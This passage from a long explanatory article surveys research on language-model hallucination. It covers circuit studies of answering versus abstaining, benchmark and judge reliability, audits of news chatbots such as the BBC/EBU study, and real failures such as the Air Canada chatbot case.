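In 2025, Anthropic described a related "known entity" circuit in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that account, features that favour declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, the name can still suppress those features, and the model makes something up. This would explain an invented book by a real author better than an invented author, but it wouldn't explain why a model contradicts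 a document that contains the fact.

### The decision to answer or abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Half of the questions were unanswerable because they had no known answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing.

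Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score, or *logit*, for every token. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined a margin:

Δ = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among the 17

If Δ is zero or more, the model is about to answer, or *commit*. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B has a Δ of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, so its most probable opening for an answer is about 26 times as likely as its most probable opening for an abstention. The sign of Δ matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

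The *false-commit rate* is the share of unanswerable questions on which Δ is zero or more. It averaged 27%, but was 39% when the passage lacked the answer and 10% when one of several documents was missing. The multi-document questions made the models cautious in general, and they also declined 42% of those that were answerable.

#### Finding the components

Each component's contribution to the margin can be calculated separately. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each promising attention head and feed-forward layer an adjustable setting between off and on. They tuned the settings to make the margin high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the settings towards on, and then while pushing them towards off. Components that stayed on despite the push towards off are *commitment-promoting*, and those that stayed off despite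 the push towards on are *abstention-promoting*. Together they make up between 2% and 12% of each model.

The components that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers. On average, the margin rose through the first 80% of the network even when the model eventually abstained, and fell only after that. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that false commitment occurs when the late correction is too weak. Training that rewards guesses could produce this bias towards answering, but the study doesn't test where the bias comes from.

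#### Steering

To steer a model, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the components that promote abstention by a factor, the *steering strength*. A strength of 1 changes nothing. The table gives the false-commit rates.

| Model | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 10 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
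| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |

At strength 3, the average rate fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. Moderate steering lowered the rates of the two Gemma models by less than three points. With extreme steering, the Gemma models improved, but the other eight models returned almost to their starting rates.

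Steering also made the models decline more questions that they could have answered, raising the average rate of false abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of correct decisions rose only from 69.2% to 69.4%. The components do influence whether a model answers, but amplifying them mostly makes it more likely to decline questions of both kinds.

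The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. A component that raises the margin by 0.3 on answerable questions and by 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it favours answering in both cases. Amplifying it would presumably make false commitment more likely. Switching off the commitment-promoting components unexpectedly changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, which makes the division into an early push and a late correction less clear.

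Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. A small classifier trained on their contributions made the right decision 81.4% of the time and reduced false abstentions to 12.7%. The same classifier trained on an equal number of other components did no better than the models' own decisions. The gains were smaller on two unfamiliar sets of questions, averaging about 7 points. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. Their findings are therefore relevant to some unsupported additions, such as a delivery date that the contract doesn't give, but not to contradictions.

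### Training on facts the model did not know

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents to teach it new facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how this affects facts the model already knew. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They first taught 2,000 of these biographies to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those people and kept the other half for testing.

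In some runs, questions about the 1,000 people who were new to the model replaced all the questions of one type, such as degree subjects. The model's accuracy on the degree subjects of people it had already learned about then fell by more than half. Accuracy on other types of question and on real facts from Wikidata fell as well. A small amount of new material reduced accuracy much less if the training also included familiar facts of the same type.

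As errors increased, the model's attention to the person's name in the question decreased. To go beyond this correlation, Dang and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output. The penalty substantially reduced errors on the affected type and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the names fell even further than without the penalty. Changes in attention therefore seem to contribute to the errors, but the loss of attention to names can't fully explain them.

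Accuracy was also higher when familiar facts made up the last 20% of the training data than when the same data was shuffled, and it came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts.

The damage spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on reasoning tasks worded like the one with new facts, but by 6% to 7% on differently worded tasks, even if they asked for the same thing. Dang and colleagues supplied no documents with the questions, so these are errors of memory. They did not test whether such training also makes a model less faithful to a document, though making less use of the names in a prompt would probably make this more likely.

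### Larger models

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a model with 32 billion weights, and Nguyen and colleagues tried their classifier on models with 27 and 35 billion.

In *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) intervened in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They treat the residual stream entering a layer as a summary of the context, and split each attention head's output into a part parallel to the stream and a part perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular share of a head's output is unusually large for its layer, they shrink that part.

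The altered 70B model followed the passage 75.3% of the time on questions where the passage's original answer had been replaced with another. An older method that adjusts only the output probabilities did better on these questions. On ordinary questions with a retrieved passage, the altered model answered correctly 79.5% of the time, more often than with any other method tested.

Zhao and colleagues set the strength of the intervention separately for different tasks, so it might help less when the user doesn't know in advance what kind of task is coming. Their explanation is also open to doubt, because when a head first brings "Lyon" into the residual stream, most of what it adds is likely to be at right angles to what was already there. The results are evidence that altering attention heads can make a fairly large model more faithful, but not that hallucinations consist of "orthogonal noise".

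None of these studies looks inside the largest current models. Outside researchers can't, because the developers of the leading commercial systems don't release the weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in Anthropic's study, was small for its time, and Anthropic has since released far more capable models.

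## Benchmark measurements of how often models depart from a source

Anyone can give a commercial model a document and count the errors in what it writes, without access to its weights. A *benchmark* gives every model the same tasks and marks them the same way, so that the counts are comparable. Error rates from different benchmarks usually aren't comparable. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached an error rate of around 1% in 2025 on LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers about mostly well-documented topics. On the HalluHard benchmark, which covers more obscure material and requires citations, models from the same family averaged error rates between 65% and 85%.

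### From a source to a percentage

A typical benchmark of faithfulness works like this:

1. The designers choose sources, such as news articles or technical manuals.
2. Each model writes a summary of every source, or answers a question about it.
3. Software splits each output into atomic claims.
4. A judge, usually another language model, compares every claim with the source.
5. The designers combine the verdicts into a rate.

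Many benchmarks skip the third step and judge each output as a whole, which can change the error rate considerably. Liu and colleagues split the TechCorp summary into three claims and marked two as false, which is an error rate of 67% by claims and 100% by summaries. Splitting "Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion" into one claim about the quarter and one about the amount would lower the rate by claims to 50% without any change to the summary. Splitting can also create errors. Liu and colleagues warn against reducing "X is likely true" to "X is true", which would penalise a model for hedging correctly.

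If 2% of a model's claims are wrong, every summary contains ten claims, and errors occur independently, about 18% of summaries contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A company could then truthfully advertise an error rate of either 2% or 18%. The share of summaries with an error could be as low as 2% if the errors cluster in a few summaries, or as high as 20% if no summary contains more than one. The rate per claim matters more to someone who looks up a single figure, while the rate per summary matters more to someone who forwards the whole summary to a client.

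The share of summaries with errors also depends on their length. If each summary contained five claims instead of ten, the same model would make errors in under 10% of them.

The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 5% of a model's summaries contain an error, and that the judge catches 80% of the bad summaries but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The reported rate is then

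0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875

or 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged summaries are fine. A perfect model would still score 5%. A model with a true rate of 10% would score 12.5%, so it would look about 1.4 times as bad as the first model when it is twice as bad. Anyone who knew the judge's two error rates could work backwards to the true rate, but they vary with the kind of text, so the correction is rarely this easy.

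### Errors that specialists disagree about

To find out how good a judge is, researchers need verdicts from people. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected them for summaries by ten models, most of them small and cheap versions. They took the summaries from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for building chatbots on business documents, and kept the passages on which automatic detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every suspicious span and gave it one of three labels:

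- *Unwanted*: the span contradicts the passage, or it adds something that is neither supported nor true.
- *Benign*: the span is clearly a hallucination, but general knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- *Questionable*: whether the span is a hallucination depends on whom you ask.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that annotators labelled either unwanted or free of errors. It fell to 0.58 when questionable cases became a separate category and benign ones counted as free of errors. Both values reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

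Whether benign additions count as errors can change which model looks best. GPT-4o had unwanted content in 39% of its summaries, the lowest rate of the ten models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth with 49%. When questionable and benign content were also counted, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped to seventh with 84%. The better choice therefore depends on whether true additions are welcome in the task. These rates are from October 2024 and from passages selected for difficulty, so they are weak evidence of how often the models erred on ordinary articles.

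### What happens when the judge changes

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests automatic judges on FaithBench, leaving out the benign and questionable cases. It reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad summaries a judge flags and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The best existing method, prompting OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 68.8%.

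Their own method, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels and the spans they marked. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84%. It flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). At those error rates, FaithJudge would report a rate of almost 17% for a model that actually produced unwanted summaries 5% of the time. The error rates are probably lower on ordinary summaries, since FaithBench consists of hard cases. FaithJudge also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed the other 50, so it doesn't treat true additions consistently.

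The method works only for articles that people have already annotated. Tamber and colleagues therefore ranked newer models on FaithBench's articles and on sources from RAGTruth, 511 tasks in all. They also had three models judge the same responses. The table shows the share each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
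|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini more than triples from the most lenient judge to the strictest, although the responses are identical. The models' ranking is much more stable. Llama 4 Maverick comes last under every judge, including when it judges itself, and the other two models swap places only once, on a difference of two responses. Similarly, Agnimo and colleagues found that for long answers about Wikipedia topics, a second judge flagged fewer errors but ranked the answers in much the same order. Leaderboards are therefore safer for choosing between models than for estimating error rates, at least when the gap between the models is large.

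A model acting as a judge may favour its own writing, so FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of responses to long documents that Jacovi and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tamber and colleagues tried a majority vote of their three judges, which can cancel out one judge's quirks but not a mistake that all three make. On RAGTruth's summaries, the vote raised balanced accuracy from o3-mini's 85% to 88%, but on question answering it did slightly worse than o3-mini alone. They kept the single judge because it costs less.

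The choice of sources affects a model's overall error rate as much as the choice of judge does, because that rate is an average over whatever mix of tasks the designers chose. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall error rate in this 2025 ranking, at 7.6%, but it had errors in 18 of 72 summaries of FaithBench articles and in only 1 of 139 answers to RAGTruth questions. Llama 3.1 8B had errors in half of its descriptions of businesses written from structured data and in about an eighth of its answers to questions.

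### Vectara's leaderboard and the reasoning models

Vectara publishes the best-known ranking of how often models depart from a source. It began in 2023 with about 1,000 mostly short articles, and by late 2025 the best models had similar scores. Vectara then replaced the articles with over 7,700 new ones on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are difficult texts, including passages from a processor's reference manual.

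Each model receives an article and instructions to summarise it in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information in the passage and inferring nothing. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals to summarise an article don't affect a model's hallucination rate, but the leaderboard lists them separately so that readers can see when a model's position may have improved because it skipped hard articles.

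Rates were higher than on the old articles, and they rose with the length and difficulty of the text. In late 2025 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model built for speed, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Several *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had much higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

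Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells HHEM and a "Hallucination Corrector", and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering readers both. Higher error rates make those products look more necessary. FaithBench and FaithJudge also come largely from Vectara's staff, although that work includes results unflattering to the company's own detector. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. Still, selling a detector gives Vectara no obvious reason to single out reasoning models, so the finding deserves an explanation on its merits.

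Reasoning might make summaries less faithful, because a model that thinks about a passage may draw conclusions from it and include them in the summary. The instructions forbid inference, so even a sensible conclusion would count as an error, much like the benign additions in FaithBench. Fan and colleagues raise a related objection, that benchmarks of this type partly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the given text.

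Another possibility is that reasoning models write longer summaries. With a fixed error rate per claim, a summary twice as long is almost twice as likely to contain an error. Vectara records average length, but its announcement doesn't compare models at equal lengths. Fan and colleagues found that models given more room to reason made more checkable claims, but they studied answers to legal questions, not summaries.

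The detector could also be wrong. Tamber and colleagues tested an open version of HHEM on whole summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 77% for text by summarisers from before ChatGPT, 64% for RAGTruth's summaries and 53% for FaithBench's. The last figure is unfairly low because FaithBench's articles were chosen using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of the ten FaithBench models with the ranking based on all the human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the wrong order and Vectara's older leaderboard put 16. The new leaderboard uses a stronger commercial version of HHEM. It flagged few summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which suggests that it rarely flags that model's good summaries by mistake. But it might wrongly flag another model's summaries more often because of their style.

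Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also differ in size, training and much else, so the gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning. A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in one model. Fan and colleagues did this with legal questions, and GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46% without reasoning to 29% with a little reasoning. More reasoning brought no steady improvement (34% at the medium setting, 26% at the highest). DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally badly with and without reasoning across all subjects.

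Other rankings don't show the pattern either. A reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first in the FaithJudge ranking. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports a test of 37 models in Chinese for both factual errors and departures from the context, and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on came first. None of these tests repeats Vectara's on the same articles. Vectara's results are good evidence that its detector flags the summaries of several reasoning models more often, but weak evidence that reasoning itself causes contradictions. A test to settle the question would have the same models summarise the same articles with and without reasoning, and people would then label the flagged sentences.

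### Real citations that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test answers based on a web search. The model picks the sources for these answers itself and the reader sees only citations, whereas a summary has one source, which the reader usually has at hand. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

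For every subject except programming, the judging software takes up to five claims from each response, looks up the cited work and reads its full text where it can, including PDFs. It then gives separate verdicts on whether the work exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA benchmark correctly but describes its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, but a reader who checked only that the link worked would miss the error.

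The table gives results from February 2026 for the questions about research papers. The last column is the share of claims that cite a real work that doesn't support them, calculated as the overall error rate minus the share of claims with a faulty reference.

| Model | Faulty reference | Content not supported | Either error | Real work, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
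| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Without search, the models cite from memory, so these are errors of parametric knowledge. Searching removed most of the faulty references for both models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it also halved the share of claims with a citation that was real but did not support the claim. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, that share hardly changed and was still nearly half, and a quick check would miss these errors because the cited sources exist.

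Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have described papers after seeing only extracts. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude more often cited encyclopaedic pages. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains the gap between the two models, so a model can apparently look more faithful because it cites sources that are easier to read.

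The judge's verdicts on content are also less reliable than those on references. Two postgraduate students labelled over 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references but only 88% of content, while the students agreed with each other on 93% of content. An error rate of 30% could therefore be off by several points, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30% and 52%.

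Search did not reduce errors on every type of question. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in 33.5% of its claims without search and 35.6% with it. On programming questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's responses with an error rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The programming results count whole responses instead of claims because the judge needs the full code to check whether a function exists. HalluHard's headline figure of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search averages this per-response rate with three per-claim rates, so it is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses.

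In most subjects the rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. A model's earlier answers are part of its context, and it cannot reliably tell invented references there from real ones. In programming the rates fell, probably because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

### Results for models released in 2026

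HalluHard tested models from 2025. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that accompanies Liu and colleagues' definition, reports results from May 2026 for somewhat newer models. It uses artificial worlds whose complete state the designers know, so they can derive the correct verdict on a claim from the world's rules, without a human annotator.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning averaged an error rate of 17.1% on the twelve hardest combinations of grid-world level and text format. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8% with reasoning and 19.5% without, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 17.9% with reasoning and 20.0% without. The much older o3 did slightly better than all three, averaging 15.5%. Its error rate was 0% on two combinations and over 30% on two others.

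These rates are high partly because the designers picked combinations on which at least five models had failed at least 20% of the time. A grid world is also very different from a contract or a news story. Still, the results suggest that newer models continue to make this sort of error, and that reasoning reduces it a little.

Developers' system cards are of limited help in updating the figures. The OpenAI tests with deleted charts and broken search tools measure whether a model admits that a source is missing, not whether it reports a source correctly. A buyer who wants the latest model's error rate on a particular kind of document will probably have to measure it by having someone check the model's output against a sample of those documents.

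### Whether a model's uncertainty gives the error away

Reading the documents is slow, and even an automatic judge costs money. If models gave lower probabilities to sentences that depart from a source, software could use those probabilities to flag the sentences. In 2026, Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 *uncertainty estimators*, which are methods for measuring how uncertain a model's output is. The simplest uses the probability the model gave to its whole response. Others compare repeated answers or ask the model whether its answer is true.

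For short factual questions without a source, every family of estimators predicted errors better than guessing. On RAGTruth, where the errors are departures from a supplied text, most were close to guessing. For Llama-2-13B, the number of tokens in the response predicted errors better than any estimator, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best estimator, which uses the model's attention patterns, reached 0.69.

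Response length predicts hallucination well partly because a RAGTruth response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one bad span, and longer responses have more room for one. Of Llama-2-13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth were hallucinated, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. If every claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, the longest responses would need about six times as many claims as the shortest to produce that difference. Among responses of similar length, the token count barely predicted hallucination.

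Some estimators reflected more than length. The probability of the whole response had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length groups for Mistral-7B, but was near chance or worse for both Llama models. An estimator that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for another model or a new task, since the ranking of estimators on one dataset hardly predicted their ranking on another.

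Agnimo and colleagues could use only three small models from 2023, because RAGTruth's human labels apply to the responses those models wrote. Larger models may have more informative probabilities, but the weakness could plausibly persist. The association that led a model to add "from South Korea" to its summary would also have given those words a high probability, so a filter that flags low-probability words would have missed them.

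## Audits and recorded failures of products in use

In an *audit*, researchers question a commercial chatbot as a customer would, and people who know the subject mark the answers. A benchmark supplies the source and the instructions, whereas a chatbot asked about the news runs its own web search, follows its developer's instructions and cites the pages it found. Audits assess the answers customers might read, but not what happens if customers believe them. Evidence of those effects comes from court judgments and press reports, which describe individual failures in detail but can't establish how common they are.

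### Two audits of news answers

In February 2025 the BBC published an audit of the assistants ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. According to Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, the BBC opened its website to the assistants and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then reviewed the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them.

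Some of the BBC's other figures come closer to measuring faithfulness. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. One Gemini answer stated that the NHS recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, but the NHS does recommend vaping for this purpose.

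The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Each put the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of the four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists at the broadcasters, 271 in all, marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

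- *Accuracy*: whether the facts are right and direct quotations match the cited source.
- *Sourcing*: whether the cited sources support the claims.
- *Opinion and fact*: whether the answer makes clear which is which.
- *Editorialisation*: whether the answer adds a point of view that the source does not contain.
- *Context*: whether a reader without expertise would get a complete and fair picture.

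Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant fault, meaning one with a material effect, such as an inaccuracy that could mislead the reader. The percentages for factual accuracy below come from the counts in the report's appendix and exclude faults in quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant fault | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotations (only answers that contain them) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
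| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% |

Gemini has by far the highest overall rate but the lowest rate of factual errors. Its overall rate is high because of sourcing. 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page, which the audit counts as a significant sourcing fault. This is a defect because readers can't check the answer, but the answer may still be correct in every detail. The 45% is therefore not a hallucination rate.

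### Altered quotations and wrong attributions

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 128 had significant faults in them. Some quotations seem to have been invented. For example, one Gemini answer quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the cited page does not contain the phrase.

Altered quotations are harder to spot because part of the wording is real. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000. She had said "savage pay cuts", which means much the same. Another Perplexity answer changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but the answer described Turkey's criteria as "unmet".

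An answer can also attribute a statement from its source to the wrong person or omit the attribution. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of the minerals deal with the United States to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the minister. Copilot took an opinion about NATO from an interview with a Czech politician and stated it as a fact. In both cases, a reader who searches the source for the words will find them and may conclude that the answer is sound.

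Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. For example, it attributed several statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC. Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable attributions like these in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The audit may have encouraged them, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by mentioning the broadcaster's name. Few ordinary users would make that request, so Gemini's rate in normal use could be lower.

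When an answer had a significant factual error, the journalists also recorded whether the error involved misreporting cited content from their own organisation. It did in 288 answers, which is about 11% of all answers and 13% of the roughly 2,180 that used the organisation's content. This is probably the audit's best estimate of how often an assistant seriously misreported a source it cited, though it leaves out misreported pages from other publishers.

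An answer can also be wrong because it accurately repeats an outdated source. Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but the BBC article it cited was from 2006, almost 20 years earlier.

### How the choice of questions affects the rate

Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant faults in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If all 30 questions had been like the second rather than the first, the share of faulty answers from the same products in the same fortnight would have been about one-fifth as large.

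The organisers started from questions that audiences often type into search engines, not questions designed to trick the assistants, and kept those that the most broadcasters had covered. They had to fix the list well in advance, so it includes few questions about developing stories, on which assistants tend to do worst. The audit may therefore understate the error rate for breaking news.

The same problem complicates the report's evidence of improvement. Among answers to the BBC's questions alone, the share with significant faults fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. That fall is too large to plausibly be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers, and it occurred even though the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants the first time. But the earlier questions were probably harder, because the BBC chose them closer to the test date. The share with significant faults in accuracy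 fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

The markers also had an interest in the result, because they worked for organisations whose articles the assistants use, and the report calls for regulation and more control over that use. But project teams checked every significant fault for evidence before counting it, which should have removed unfair verdicts. The published examples are specific enough for outsiders to check.

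All of these answers are from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o. The EBU was still citing the figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the closest thing to a repeat, a Polish replication that a readership research organisation presented in January 2026, with results close to those from other countries.

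NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an audit in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

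The EBU's 45% fault rate and NPR's 25% don't show that assistants improved, because the two audits counted different things. Only NPR's audit compared assistants with ordinary search. It found that chatbots exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than search results did, while the AI summaries above the search results did worse. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell from the EBU's figure whether to go back to a search engine.

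### Science, medicine and law

A research summary can report every figure correctly and still mislead by stating too broad a conclusion. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the researchers' own. For example, if a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in the patients studied, a summary might state that the drug reduces pain. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

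These unsupported additions are subtle because the model broadens a claim rather than adding a new fact. Some may be harmless matters of style, since scientists also use the present tense for results they consider established. But a doctor deciding whether a finding applies to an 80-year-old patient needs to know that the trial enrolled nobody over 65.

In medicine, the source is often a conversation. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports a study in which clinicians compared machine-written notes with transcripts of consultations. They marked 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences as hallucinated. If errors occurred independently at that rate, more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Some of the researchers worked for a company that develops such software, and the test varied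 prompts and workflows to reduce errors, so the rate does not apply to every product on the market.

A 2026 study in *BMJ Open*, sometimes cited alongside such work, put 50 medical questions to five chatbots and rated about half of the answers problematic. It judged the answers against medical knowledge, so it measures factuality and does not estimate how often a chatbot misreports a leaflet that a patient pastes in.

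Retrieval should work well in legal research tools because they search curated databases of real judgments. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Their questions included some with false premises, so the rates are not an estimate of how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary legal work.

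### Failures with a known source

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt believed the chatbot, bought full-price tickets and later applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

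A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt an answer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that he could have followed the link. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

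The Air Canada case is a clear example of a contradiction, but the chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release.

In 2024, Apple used a language model in an iPhone feature that condensed several notifications into one line. That December, users of the BBC's app saw a summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. He was alive and in custody. Users also saw a summary saying that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, although he had not yet played the final. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025.

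There is no record of how many people believed the summaries or whether anyone acted on them. The main harm was to the BBC, because the false headlines appeared under its name. Readers could have opened the app to check, but lock-screen summaries are meant to save them from doing that.

### Invented authorities

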